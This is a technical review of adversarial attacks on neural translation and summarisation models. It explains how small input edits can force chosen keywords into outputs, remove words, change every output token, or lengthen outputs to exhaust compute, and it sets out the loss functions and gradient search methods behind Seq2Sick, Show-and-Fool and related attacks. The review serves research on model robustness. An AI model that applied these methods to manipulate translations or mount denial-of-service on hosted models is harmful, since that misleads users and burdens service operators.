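# Adversarial attacks on sequence-to-sequence text models that control output length or keywords

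## Sequence-to-sequence models and what an attack on them can aim at

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that reads one text and writes another. Machine translation is the standard use, and summarisation is another. An adversarial attack on such a model changes the input slightly to make the output wrong. While an image classifier can only give the wrong label, a translation model can drop a word, add one that has no counterpart in the source, or keep writing long after the sentence should have ended. Since about 2018, researchers have built attacks that aim for a particular failure, such as making the output very long or making it include a chosen word.

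A single wrong word can do harm. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, recall a case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and a wrongful arrest followed. The system had mistaken one word for another that differs from it by one character. This error was accidental, but an attacker would look for errors like it. Long outputs do harm that is easier to measure, because they use up computing time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, worry that such outputs could be used for denial of service against models that companies rent out through the cloud, and could break other software that receives far more text than it expects.

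### How the model writes a sentence

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, one of the first attacks on these models, print a conveniently short example. Their English–German translator received "A child is splashing in the water." and wrote "Ein Kind im Wasser." (The splashing got lost, with no attacker involved.)

The model first cuts the input into tokens. In this translator, a token is a whole word or a punctuation mark. Many other translators use pieces of words, which *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) recommends as a compromise between the flexibility of single characters and the efficiency of full words. Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. The first half of the model, the encoder, goes through the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ in order and updates a hidden state at each one, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$.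 In the simplest design, the last state, $h_N$, summarizes the whole sentence.

The second half, the decoder, produces the translation one token at a time. At each step it takes the summary and the token it has just produced, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the output vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest logit, which is "Ein" at the first step. "Ein" goes back in as input and the next step gives "Kind", then "im", "Wasser" and the full stop. At the sixth step the end token, a special token that stands for no word, has the highest logit, and the translation is finished.

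Beam search keeps several partial translations at once instead of one, extends each, and picks the best complete translation at the end.

### Where the length of the output comes from

No part of the input specifies how long the output will be. Wang and colleagues define output length under greedy decoding as the first step at which the end token has the highest probability, so the length is known only when the model reaches that step. The program running the model also sets a maximum number of tokens, called the decoding limit, and cuts the output off there if the model has not produced an end token.

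The encoder runs once per input and the decoder runs once per output token, so longer outputs take more computation. When a short input produces a long output, the output length almost entirely determines the amount of computation. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states that output length determines it "instead of the input", which slightly overstates the point because the encoder still has to process every input token. Chen, Liu and colleagues inserted one letter into a German sentence and sent both versions to a public translation model hosted on Hugging Face. The original took 0.876 seconds and the altered sentence took 20.382 seconds, about 23 times as long.

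In 2022, most public translation models had decoding limits far above the length of a normal translation. Chen and colleagues examined the settings of 1,455 public models. Of the 1,400 that specified a decoding limit, 97.86% had one between 500 and 600 tokens, and none had a time limit. By comparison, in a large collection of United Nations documents, the median English translation of a Chinese sentence had a length of 41 and the longest 179. Developers have a reason to set high limits, because the ratio of output to input length varies a great deal between sentences. A limit of 42 would have cut off about half of the Chinese–Russian translations in the same collection.

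Most chatbots use decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and continue a text instead of mapping one text to another. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that these models still stop under the same two conditions. Among the ten most downloaded models in its survey, the limit ranged from 50 to 4,096 tokens.

### Small changes to a text

The terms used to describe attacks come from work on images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines the minimal perturbation of an input $x$ as the smallest change $\delta$ for which the classifier's answer $F(x+\delta)$ is no longer the correct label $y$. This definition suits images because pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can shift every one by an amount too small to see. The gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each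 input value, gives the direction of the shift.

Text allows no such small shift, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "child" to "water". The smallest possible edit replaces, inserts or deletes a whole token or character, and a reader can usually see it. The gradient can still be computed, because embeddings are numbers, but following it almost never leads to the embedding of an actual word.

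An attacker also needs access to the gradient. White-box attackers have it because they can read the model's weights. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs or scores that come back. Xu and colleagues consider the black-box setting more practical, since companies usually keep their parameters private. The white-box setting is more realistic than it sounds for the translators in these studies, because many of them can be downloaded publicly.

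If every edit is visible in principle, attack studies have to define "small", and they do so in several ways. One measure is edit distance, the number of substitutions, additions and deletions that separate two texts, often divided by the length of the text. Cheng and colleagues' attack turned the sentence about the child into "A children is unionists in the water.", an edit distance of two words out of seven. Limits on edits vary widely. Chen and colleagues allow one to three edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues allow changes to up to 20% of the characters, and Wang and colleagues allow changes to a set share of the tokens, which was 100% in one experiment.

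BLEU scores the overlap between two texts. It takes the geometric mean of four shares, which are the proportions of the first text's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the second, and applies a penalty if the first text is too short. For the two sentences about the child, counting the full stop as a token, the shares are 6/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5, and BLEU is about 0.38. Changing two words lowers the score by more than half because, in a short sentence, it breaks most of the longer runs. The score would be the same if the new words were perfect synonyms.

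These studies apply BLEU to different texts. Cheng and colleagues compute it between the original and altered *input*, where a high value means the attacker changed little. Ebrahimi and colleagues compute it on the *output*, where a low value means damage, and they report it on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.

Embedding similarity is a proxy for similarity in meaning. It compares the vectors of two words or sentences, usually by the angle between them, so a synonym should count as a smaller change than an unrelated word. Raina and Gales (2023) warn in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* that closeness in the embedding space does not guarantee that a human would overlook the change. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) argues for edits that preserve the meaning of the input, and the related chapter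 of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that chrF, another overlap score, agrees with human judgement better than BLEU.

### What counts as success

A sequence-to-sequence model has far more possible outputs than a classifier. An ImageNet image classifier has 1,000 possible answers, while one of the translators that Chen and colleagues tested has a vocabulary of 65,001 tokens, which makes about $10^{24}$ possible five-token outputs. Forcing the model to write one exact sentence is therefore very hard, and Cheng and colleagues note that some sentences are impossible to produce. So researchers usually aim for a property that many outputs share.

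| Goal | Success test | Applied to "Ein Kind im Wasser." |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | The new output differs from the old one somewhere | One different word is enough |
| Lower quality | BLEU against a reference translation falls | The output shares fewer runs of words with a human translation |
| Non-overlapping | The new output differs from the old one at every position | The first word is not "Ein", the second is not "Kind", and so on |
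| Keyword | Every chosen word appears in the output | "Hund" (dog) turns up somewhere |
| Word removal | The translation of a chosen word disappears | "Kind" is gone |
| Greater length | The output passes a set number of tokens | The output runs past 100 tokens, say |

The weakest of these goals is to change the output in any way. Cheng and colleagues leave it out as trivial, because the word that changes may be "the" or "a".

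Loss of translation quality turned out to be a poor way to tell a sophisticated attack from a crude one. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one character in every word of French sentences. The English output was very poor whether they chose the replacement characters using gradients (a BLEU score of 4.27) or at random (6.98). When they swapped neighbouring characters in German sentences, random choice did slightly more damage than gradients (4.74 against 4.94). They concluded that comparing attacks on such a brittle system is meaningful only if the attacks have a specific goal.

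The non-overlapping test is looser than its name suggests. Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but they score it position by position. The altered sentence about the child produced "Kinder sind in der Wasser" followed by some garbled text, and it passes even though "Wasser" also appears in the original translation, one position earlier. A translation that only gained a word at the front could pass too.

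For keyword attacks, Cheng and colleagues let the chosen words appear anywhere in the output, but count a success only if all of them appear. In their example, a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters has its meaning reversed when "verhaftet" (arrests) replaces "hilft" (helps) in the German output. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, pursue the same goal and build similarity to the original input into the search. Ebrahimi and colleagues set a stricter goal, in which the new word must replace a particular old one and the rest of the translation should stay the same.

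They measure that last condition with a ratio, which they also use for word removal. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{adv}$ the translation after the attack, and $T_p$ a perfect result, in which only the chosen word has given way to a marker for an unknown word. The attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha .$$

A higher $\alpha$ rules out attacks that remove the word by turning the whole sentence into gibberish. The formula makes sense only together with a check that the word is gone, because an unchanged translation scores above 1.

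Length attacks need a threshold. Wang and colleagues write it as a specification, $\ell(x) \le \hat{K}$ for every permitted input $x$, where $\ell(x)$ is the output length in tokens. A single input with a longer output breaks the specification. Chen and colleagues use a relative threshold, counting an attack as successful when the extra decoding steps exceed a chosen multiple of the variation among ordinary sentences of the same input length. This is sensible because ordinary translations vary a lot in length.

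The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that meet the attack's own test. A 90% rate for one goal and a 60% rate for another therefore don't show which attack is stronger. Even within one goal, some successes are invalid because the changed output is a correct response to the changed input. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of German "nacht" (night) altered to "nackt" (naked), which can correctly be translated as "nude". They avoid the problem by allowing character changes only where the result is not a known word. Others have been less careful, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, judge the results of earlier targeted attacks on translators to be largely overestimated.

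### Goal, edit and search

The names of these attacks can be confusing because some describe a goal and others describe a method. "Keyword attack" and "output-lengthening attack" describe what the output should look like after the attack. "Word-substitution attack" describes a method of ranking the input words by their influence on the output, then replacing the most influential ones with similar words. Most word-substitution attacks try to lower quality or flip a label, but the method doesn't require either goal.

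Raina and Gales show that a standard attack method can easily be given a new goal. They use ordinary word substitution to make a translation read as more positive or more negative than it should. They delete each word of the source sentence in turn, measure how much the sentiment of the translation shifts, and replace the words that have the largest effect with synonyms. In one German–English example, the translation's positive score rose from 8% to 61%. Ranking words by their effect on the number of output tokens instead would give a word-substitution attack that lengthens the output.

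An attack's goal can be chosen separately from its method of editing the input. Chen and colleagues pursue a single goal, longer output, with three kinds of edit: inserting characters, replacing tokens, and replacing tokens while keeping the sentence's grammatical structure. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the same gradient method to rank edits whether the goal is to lower output quality, remove a word from the output, or replace one. They change only the loss function, which is the quantity the search tries to raise.

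However, they also changed the search method with the goal. For lower quality they edited all words at once, for removal they made one edit at a time, and for replacement, the hardest goal, they used a beam search over edits. The difference between their success rates for removal and replacement therefore reflects the search method as well as the difficulty of the goal. Their comparison of gradient-guided with random edits is cleaner because at least the goal is the same.

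The problem gets worse when the two attacks come from different papers. Chen and colleagues compare their length attack with *Seq2Sick*, which they describe as an attack that makes the output entirely different from the original. *Seq2Sick* lengthens the output far less, but it wasn't designed to lengthen it. The two attacks also search for their edits in different ways, so the gap in output length doesn't show which search is better. Testing that would require giving both searches the same goal and the same limit on edits.

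## Loss functions that insert or remove chosen words

A test such as "the keyword appears in the output" has only two results, pass and fail, which gives a gradient nothing to follow. Gradient-based attacks therefore replace the test with a loss, a number that changes gradually as the output gets closer to passing. Cheng and colleagues compute theirs from the logits at each output position. Their attack, *Seq2Sick*, minimises

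$$L(X+\delta)+\lambda R(\delta),$$

where $X$ stands for the embeddings of the input, $\delta$ for the change to them, and $R$ for a penalty on large changes. A smaller $\lambda$ makes success more likely but allows a larger change. The goal of the attack enters only through $L$. (Minimising the sum over real words is a separate problem.)

### Changing the word at every position

Let $s_1,\dots,s_M$ be the tokens of the original output, and let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the logit of token $y$ at position $t$ after the input has changed. Under greedy decoding, the old token disappears from position $t$ exactly when another token has a higher logit. The non-overlapping attack therefore needs

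$$z_t^{(s_t)} < \max_{y\neq s_t} z_t^{(y)} \quad\text{for every } t .$$

Subtracting the right side from the left gives a number that is positive while the old token leads and negative once another token has overtaken it. Cheng and colleagues add up these numbers, but none of them can count for less than $-\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{non-overlap}}=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}.$$

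This is a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line and then goes flat. The margin parameter $\epsilon \ge 0$ sets where the flat part begins.

Without the floor, a failed attack can have a lower loss than a successful one. Suppose the output has two positions. One altered input puts the old token 10 behind at position 1 but leaves it 2 ahead at position 2, for a total of $-8$. Another puts the old token 1 behind at both positions, for a total of $-2$. Only the second input succeeds, but the first has the lower loss. With a margin of 1, which limits each position's loss to at least $-1$, the totals become $1$ and $-2$, so the successful input has the lower loss.

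Four of the five people who wrote *Seq2Sick* had used a hinge of this kind a few months earlier, in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). That paper presents Show-and-Fool, an attack on image captioning models. The attack aims to make particular words appear, so it reverses the hinge. The gradient with respect to the wanted word's logit is $-1$ until that word leads by the margin and 0 afterwards, so only positions that have not yet reached the margin contribute to the gradient.

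According to Cheng and colleagues, a larger margin gives a more confident output and a higher success rate, but takes more iterations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a larger margin also makes an image altered to fool one captioning model more likely to fool a second. At their heaviest weighting of the attack loss, the BLEU score between the second model's captions and the attacker's target was 0.198 with a margin of 1, 0.240 with a margin of 5 and 0.245 with a margin of 10. The average size of the change to the image grew from 4.5 to 11.0 and then to 21.8, so raising the margin from 5 to 10 nearly doubled the change but barely raised the score. When the input is a sentence, a larger margin may require changing another whole word.

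Like the success test, this loss does not penalise an old word that turns up at a different position. In one of Cheng and colleagues' successful attacks on a summarisation model, the output changed from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river". The word "river" moved from fourth place to sixth, past the end of the original summary. In another, the output changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which takes three of its five words from the original. Cheng and colleagues print three of these summaries as examples of completely different output, but only one shares no words with its original.

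TextAttack, a software library that includes this goal, also compares the outputs word by word. Its code counts the positions that differ, up to the end of the shorter text, and divides by the length of the original output. An output shorter than the original can therefore never reach the full score required for success. "A vision for the world" would score 5/9 and fail, although Cheng and colleagues count it as a success. TextAttack's version needs no logits, so a black-box attacker could use it, but its score does not improve when an original word is merely close to being replaced.

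### Placing a keyword anywhere

For a keyword $k$, the attacker needs its logit to be the highest at some position. The gap at position $t$ is the amount by which $k$ trails its best rival:

$$g_t(k)=\max_{y\neq k} z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)} .$$

Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. A gap of 0.4 makes the top token $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$ times as probable as the keyword, and a gap of 3.1 makes it about 22 times as probable.

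For a set of keywords $K$, Cheng and colleagues use the loss

$$L_{\text{keywords}}=\sum_{k\in K}\;\min_{1\le t\le M}\;\max\{-\epsilon,\,g_t(k)\}.$$

Taking the minimum over positions allows each keyword to appear anywhere in the output. Summing the gaps over all positions would favour an output that repeats the keyword throughout. With the minimum, each keyword's gradient comes only from the position where its gap is smallest. The loss sums over keywords because every keyword has to appear.

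Cheng and colleagues give examples with the keywords "police" and "arrest". The summary "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages" became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", and "yeltsin stays home after illness" became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". The keywords appear at different positions in the two outputs. The loss doesn't require them to be adjacent or in order, and it doesn't require the sentence to make sense, as the first example shows.

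Each logit also depends on the output tokens before it, so computing the loss requires feeding a sentence into the decoder. When the target is a complete caption, Chen, Zhang and colleagues feed in that caption. When only keywords are specified, the rest of the sentence isn't known in advance, so they start with the original caption and replace it every five steps with the caption the model now produces.

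The loss matches greedy decoding, since it requires the keyword to have the highest logit at its position. Cheng and colleagues' models instead use beam search with five partial outputs, so the final output can include tokens that did not have the highest logit. An attack can therefore satisfy the loss but fail the success test, or pass the test without satisfying the loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on removing and replacing words by using greedy decoding both for the attack's gradients and for the model under attack.

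### Two keywords at one position

Suppose an attacker has two keywords and the output has three positions, with these gaps:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword 1 trails by | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Keyword 2 trails by | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Both keywords have their smallest gap at position 2. The loss is $0.4+0.3=0.7$, and following its gradient tends to raise both keywords' scores there, but the position can hold only one token. Cheng and colleagues call this problem keyword collision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with "dog" and "cat" as the two most likely second words of a caption. The caption can begin "A dog" or "A cat" but not both, so a very small loss does not mean that both animals will appear.

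The search can get stuck here. Suppose both keywords score above every other token at position 2, with keyword 2 ahead by 0.2. Each keyword's gap is then measured against the other, so the gaps are $-0.2$ for keyword 2 and $0.2$ for keyword 1, and they cancel. They cancel for any lead smaller than the margin, so the loss and its gradient are both 0. A successful attack would have a loss of $-2\epsilon$, but the zero gradient gives the search no direction to follow.

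Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask, which replaces the hinge term $x$ at a position by infinity if a keyword already has the highest logit there:

$$m_t(x)=\begin{cases}+\infty & \text{if } \arg\max_y z_t^{(y)}\in K\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the margin is 1 and keyword 2 takes the lead at position 2 by 0.2, while the gaps at positions 1 and 3 stay the same. Keyword 1 can no longer use position 2, and its gaps are 2.0 at position 1 and 3.1 at position 3, so the minimum moves to position 1. The loss rises from 0.7 to $2.0-0.2=1.8$, even though one of the two keywords is now in place.

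Read literally, the printed formula instead excludes position 2 for every keyword, including keyword 2, which is already there. The two keywords would then collide at position 1, where keyword 1 has its minimum and keyword 2 has its smallest remaining gap, 1.5. The loss would be $2.0+1.5=3.5$, with no credit for keyword 2 already being in place. Even an attack with a single keyword would be affected, because the loss would jump when the attack succeeded.

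The formula is unchanged in the version that Cheng and colleagues published in 2020, but they explain that an occupied position is out of consideration for the "remaining keywords", so they clearly meant a keyword already in place to keep its position. Show-and-Fool's formula handles this correctly by masking a position for keyword $k$ only if the top token belongs to $K\setminus\{k\}$, the set of the other keywords. It also uses a large finite number instead of infinity.

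The corrected mask still assigns positions first-come, first-served. In the example, keyword 2 takes position 2 and keyword 1 takes position 1, so the original logit gaps to close total $0.3+2.0=2.3$. Swapping the positions would need only $0.4+1.5=1.9$. Logit gaps are a rough guide to how much the input has to change, but the example shows that the mask can prevent a collision without finding the easiest arrangement.

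A failed attack can still insert some of its keywords. Show-and-Fool did not get all three keywords into the caption for 4% of its test images, but those captions contained about 1.5 of the keywords on average.

### Removing or replacing one word

Ebrahimi and colleagues attack translation models that read characters. They build their losses from the log-loss, which for a single output word $y$ is $J(x,y)=-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives that word. To remove a word $y_t$, they maximise $J(x,y_t)$, which makes the word less probable. They call this a controlled attack. It could protect privacy by making sensitive information harder to translate, or corrupt the meaning of a sentence by deleting "not" or "joked".

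To replace a word, which they call a targeted attack, they maximise $-J(x,y_{t'})$, where $y_{t'}$ is the new word. This makes the new word more probable. The loss needs no separate term for removing the old word, because the new word takes its place.

Neither loss has a term that penalizes changes to the rest of the translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure those changes afterwards with their BLEU ratio, which varies a lot between examples. One attack replaced "feminist" with "ruin" and changed nothing else, for a ratio of 1.00. Replacing "competition" with "throwaway" also added the word "planet", and the ratio was 0.70. Removing a swear word changed most of the second half of its sentence, and the ratio was 0.52.

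The log-loss is closely related to the gap in the keyword loss. Writing out the softmax gives

$$-\log p(k)=\log\sum_y e^{z^{(y)}}-z^{(k)} .$$

The first term on the right is a smooth version of the maximum. It is never smaller than the highest logit and exceeds that logit by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The main difference is that the log-loss has no flat part. It keeps falling towards zero as the keyword becomes more probable, so a search with several keywords can keep raising the probability of one that is already in place.

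Another reason Chen, Zhang and colleagues recommend logits is that the gradient of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Some defences deliberately push probabilities to these extremes. This argument is weaker for the log-loss because the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which stays close to 1 for an improbable word and, apart from rounding errors, vanishes only when the word is already almost certain.

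The choice between hinge loss and log-loss made little difference on the undefended captioning model. With one keyword, the hinge loss succeeded on 97.1% of images and the log-loss on 99.2%. With three keywords, the rates were 96.0% and 95.7%.

*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) criticises Show-and-Fool for dropping the softmax's normalising term, the logarithm of the sum above. The Show-and-Fool derivation treats this term as a constant, but it changes when the attacker changes the image. The criticism is correct, but the omission doesn't affect the condition for success, because the hinge compares the keyword with its best rival and the term, which is the same for both, cancels out. The omission would be serious if the loss only raised the keyword's own logit, since the rival logits could rise too.

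### Choosing the easiest position

Ebrahimi and colleagues' replacement attack must put the new word in the old word's position, where most words in the vocabulary are very unlikely to fit. The researchers therefore choose the new word by its rank in the model's predictions, starting with the second most likely word. The success rate with the hundredth most likely word is less than a tenth of the rate with the second.

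Sadrizadeh and colleagues also use the log-loss, under its other common name, cross-entropy, but they leave the position free. For a keyword $k$, they first find the position with the smallest gap,

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\; g_t(k),$$

and then minimise $-\log p(k)$ at that position. They choose $t^*$ again at every iteration, because a change to the input affects the logits at all positions. In the example above, keyword 1 starts with gaps of 2.0, 0.4 and 3.1, so the attack begins at position 2. If the next change to the input turned the gaps into 0.3, 0.9 and 3.0, the attack would switch to position 1. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that the success rate "highly drops" when they fix the position instead.

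That result supports leaving the keyword's position free, but it doesn't explain why their attack would do better than *Seq2Sick*. *Seq2Sick*'s keyword loss takes a minimum over positions, so the position it picks can also change whenever the logits change. Given the same logits, both attacks pick the same position for a single keyword that has not yet appeared. They differ in the loss they apply at that position and in how they keep the altered sentence close to the original.

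The position with the smallest gap is also not always the one where the keyword is most probable. Suppose the keyword has a probability of 0.05 at one position, where the top token has 0.06, and 0.30 at a second, where the top token has 0.60. The gaps in log-probability are 0.18 and 0.69, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues' rule picks the first position. The log-loss version of Show-and-Fool would pick the second because it uses the position where the keyword's probability is highest.

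Letting the keyword appear at any position helps partly because more outputs count as a success, but that effect is modest. With the 65,001-token vocabulary, about five times as many five-token outputs contain a given word somewhere as contain it at one fixed position. The bigger advantage is probably that the attack can start at the position where the keyword is already closest to being chosen. In the example, the attack has to close a gap of only 0.4, while the gap at a fixed position might have been 3.1.

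In the Show-and-Fool experiments, placing one keyword in the caption took a smaller average change to the image (1.589) than producing a complete target caption (2.213). Placing two or three keywords took a larger change (2.363 and 2.626), even though a complete caption fixes every word. This may be because the model had already produced each complete target caption for another image, so its words were known to fit together. With keywords alone, the search also has to find a sentence that fits all of them.

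The attacker also does not control how the keyword affects the sentence. In one of Sadrizadeh and colleagues' English–French examples, the keyword was "programme". The attack succeeded by changing "plan de sauvetage" (rescue plan) in the original translation to "programme de sauvetage" (rescue programme), which means almost the same thing.

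## From gradients to changed words

A gradient shows how to move each input embedding to lower the loss, but an attacker has to submit words. The simplest way to get them is to move the embeddings freely until the loss is low, then replace each one with the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues tried this with keyword targets on 100 sentences from Gigaword, a collection of news text, and it failed on all of them.

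The point where the loss is low almost always lies between the embeddings of real words. If an embedding has moved less than half the distance to its closest neighbour, the nearest word is still the original one, so the text does not change. If it has moved a long way, the nearest word may be far from the new point, and a low loss at that point is no evidence of a low loss at the word. Cheng and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the long distances typical of high-dimensional spaces.

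Wang and colleagues found the same gap when they attacked output length. When the attack could set the selected embeddings to any vector, it pushed the output past 500 tokens every time. When it had to use real tokens, its success rate was fairly low unless it could change a large share of the sentence. They conclude that the discrete input is the bottleneck.

### Returning to real words after every step

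Cheng and colleagues address this with projected gradient descent, which returns to real words after every step instead of once at the end, so that every gradient is computed on an actual sentence. Let $W$ be the set of embeddings of real words, $x_i$ the embedding of the $i$-th input word and $\delta_i$ the change to it. Each iteration computes the gradient for the current sentence, moves every $\delta_i$ a small step against it, and then projects by replacing each $x_i + \delta_i$ with the nearest member of $W$.

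If the step is too short, every embedding projects back to the word it started from. The sentence doesn't change, so the next gradient is identical and the search repeats the same step until it runs out of iterations. A very long step moves embeddings into the empty regions where the simple method failed.

Projection can also change the direction of a step. Suppose a word sits at $(0,0)$, the gradient step moves it to $(0.6, 0)$, and the only other word nearby is at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The other word is 0.51 away from the new point and the original is 0.6 away, so the search picks the other word. Half of the resulting move is in a direction the gradient step did not take, and the loss may well rise.

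### Group lasso

A gradient step moves every embedding in the sentence, so the attack needs a reason to leave most words alone. A common penalty on the size of a change is its squared norm, but the pull of that penalty fades as the change gets smaller, so it rarely brings a change all the way to zero. Cheng and colleagues use group lasso, which adds up the norms without squaring them:

$$R(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 .$$

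Its pull has the same strength however small the change is. In practice, the attack subtracts a fixed threshold from the norm of each change $v_i$ after the gradient step, and sets the change to zero if its norm is below the threshold:

$$u_i=\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{\eta\lambda_1}{\lVert v_i\rVert_2}\Big\}\,v_i .$$

The threshold is the step size $\eta$ times the penalty weight $\lambda_1$. Suppose it is 0.5. A change of $(0.48, 0.64)$ has norm 0.8 and shrinks to $(0.18, 0.24)$, which has norm 0.3 and points in the same direction. Another word's change, with an original norm of 0.3, becomes zero, so that word stays the same. A squared penalty of the same weight would halve the two original norms to 0.4 and 0.15, so neither change would become zero.

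The word with the larger change may also stay the same after projection. Its embedding is now 0.3 from the original, so projection can replace the word only with one whose embedding is within 0.3 of the new point, and therefore within 0.6 of the original. Without the shrinkage, the replacement could have been up to 1.6 from the original.

Projection cancels any change too small to reach another word. A squared penalty that leaves nearly every change nonzero therefore does not necessarily replace most of the input, as Cheng and colleagues argue it would. Group lasso helps by removing changes that are large enough to reach another word but do little for the attack.

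### Gradient regularisation

Cheng and colleagues add another penalty, which they call gradient regularisation, to keep the search out of regions with few words. (Despite the name, it constrains the embeddings and not the gradient.) It is the distance from each embedding to the nearest real word,

$$D(z)=\min_{w\in W}\lVert z-w\rVert_2 ,$$

with weight $\lambda_2$. Its gradient is cheap to compute because it involves only the nearest word, and a step against it moves the embedding straight towards that word.

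This penalty seems to add nothing when the search projects after every step. Each iteration starts at real words, where the distance is already zero and the penalty doesn't push in any direction. Just before the projection, it does pull each point towards its nearest word, but that can't change which word is nearest. The penalty would matter if the search took several steps between projections.

### A corrected update

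The pseudocode that Cheng and colleagues published in 2020 adds the gradient of the loss where it should subtract it, so it increases the loss it is meant to minimise. It also sets each change to zero before comparing its norm with the threshold, so the comparison always fails and the changes from earlier iterations are lost. The shrinkage comes before the gradient step, so it doesn't remove small new changes, and $\lambda_2$ is missing. These are probably errors in the printed version only, since an attack that raised its own loss would be unlikely to achieve the success rates they report.

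The objective itself implies the following update for each word:

$$\begin{aligned}
v_i&=\delta_i-\eta\,\nabla_{\delta_i}\big[L(X+\delta)+\lambda_2 D(x_i+\delta_i)\big]\\
u_i&=\max\{0,\;1-\eta\lambda_1/\lVert v_i\rVert_2\}\,v_i\\
w_i&=\arg\min_{w\in W}\lVert x_i+u_i-w\rVert_2\\
\delta_i&\leftarrow w_i-x_i
\end{aligned}$$

The lines take a gradient step, shrink the change, find the nearest word, and record the new change.

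The threshold also acts on words that the attack has already replaced. Suppose the loss has reached its floor, so its gradient is zero, and the threshold is 0.5. If a replacement's embedding is 0.9 from the original word's, the threshold pulls it to 0.4, which is closer to the original than to the replacement, so the edit is undone. An embedding 1.2 away moves to 0.7 and projects back to the same replacement, unless some other word is closer. The penalty can therefore remove a close replacement and leave a distant one, so it makes sense to stop as soon as the attack succeeds.

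This is a white-box attack, since it needs the gradients and the embedding table. Each iteration takes one backward pass through the model, which covers all words at once. Cheng and colleagues identify the projection as the step that takes the most computation. For a 30-word sentence and a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, the size of the translator's vocabulary in Wang and colleagues' study, the search computes about 1.1 million distances per iteration. Approximate nearest-neighbour methods can reduce that number.

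The penalties limit how many words change and how far they move in the model's embedding space, but neither measures meaning. In one example, the attack changed a single word in a long sentence about Yugoslavia, replacing "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", so that the president "has jean-sebastien most units of his army back" to barracks. Cheng and colleagues checked 500 altered sentences with a sentiment classifier and found that the sentiment had changed in only 2.2% of them. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because a sentence can keep its sentiment even after losing its verb.

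Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. On one set of news sentences it rose from 102 for the originals to 114 after non-overlapping attacks, 160 after attacks with one keyword and 352 with two. They take these numbers to mean that the sentences keep their syntactic structure. This is plausible for the non-overlapping attacks, but much less so for the two-keyword attacks, which more than tripled perplexity.

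### Projection through a language model

A translation model learns its embeddings for translation, so words that are close together in its embedding space may differ in meaning. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore measure closeness in the embedding space of a language model, GPT-2. They use Wikipedia text to train a linear map from the translation model's embeddings to GPT-2's while also fine-tuning GPT-2. The attack still takes the gradient step in the translation model's space. For the projection, it maps the moved embedding and the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary into GPT-2's space, then picks the token whose vector has the smallest angle to the moved one.

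The attack also keeps a list of the sentences it has already produced, because a short step may project back to one of them. When that happens, it discards the projection and continues from the unprojected embeddings, so that short steps add up until they reach a new sentence. After each iteration, it translates the current sentence and stops if the translation contains the keyword.

Their similarity penalty is the average cosine distance between the original tokens and the new ones, where $\mathbf v_i$ and $\mathbf v_i'$ are the language-model vectors of token $i$ before and after the change:

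$$L_{\text{sim}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{\mathbf v_i^{\top}\mathbf v_i'}{\lVert \mathbf v_i\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf v_i'\rVert}\right).$$

They start with a weight of 10 on this penalty and retry with 4 and then 1 if the attack fails. Because the penalty is an average, a single replacement adds less to it in a longer sentence. In a sentence of 27 tokens, the average length of their English–French test sentences, replacing a token with one at cosine distance 0.5 adds $10\times0.5/27\approx0.19$ to the weighted penalty when the weight is 10. Raising the keyword's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 is enough to offset that. In a sentence of nine tokens, the same replacement adds three times as much.

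The attack is white-box and requires the extra training before it can attack a new translator. After that training, inserting "guerre" (war) into French translations took 8.2 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 38.4 seconds for *Seq2Sick*.

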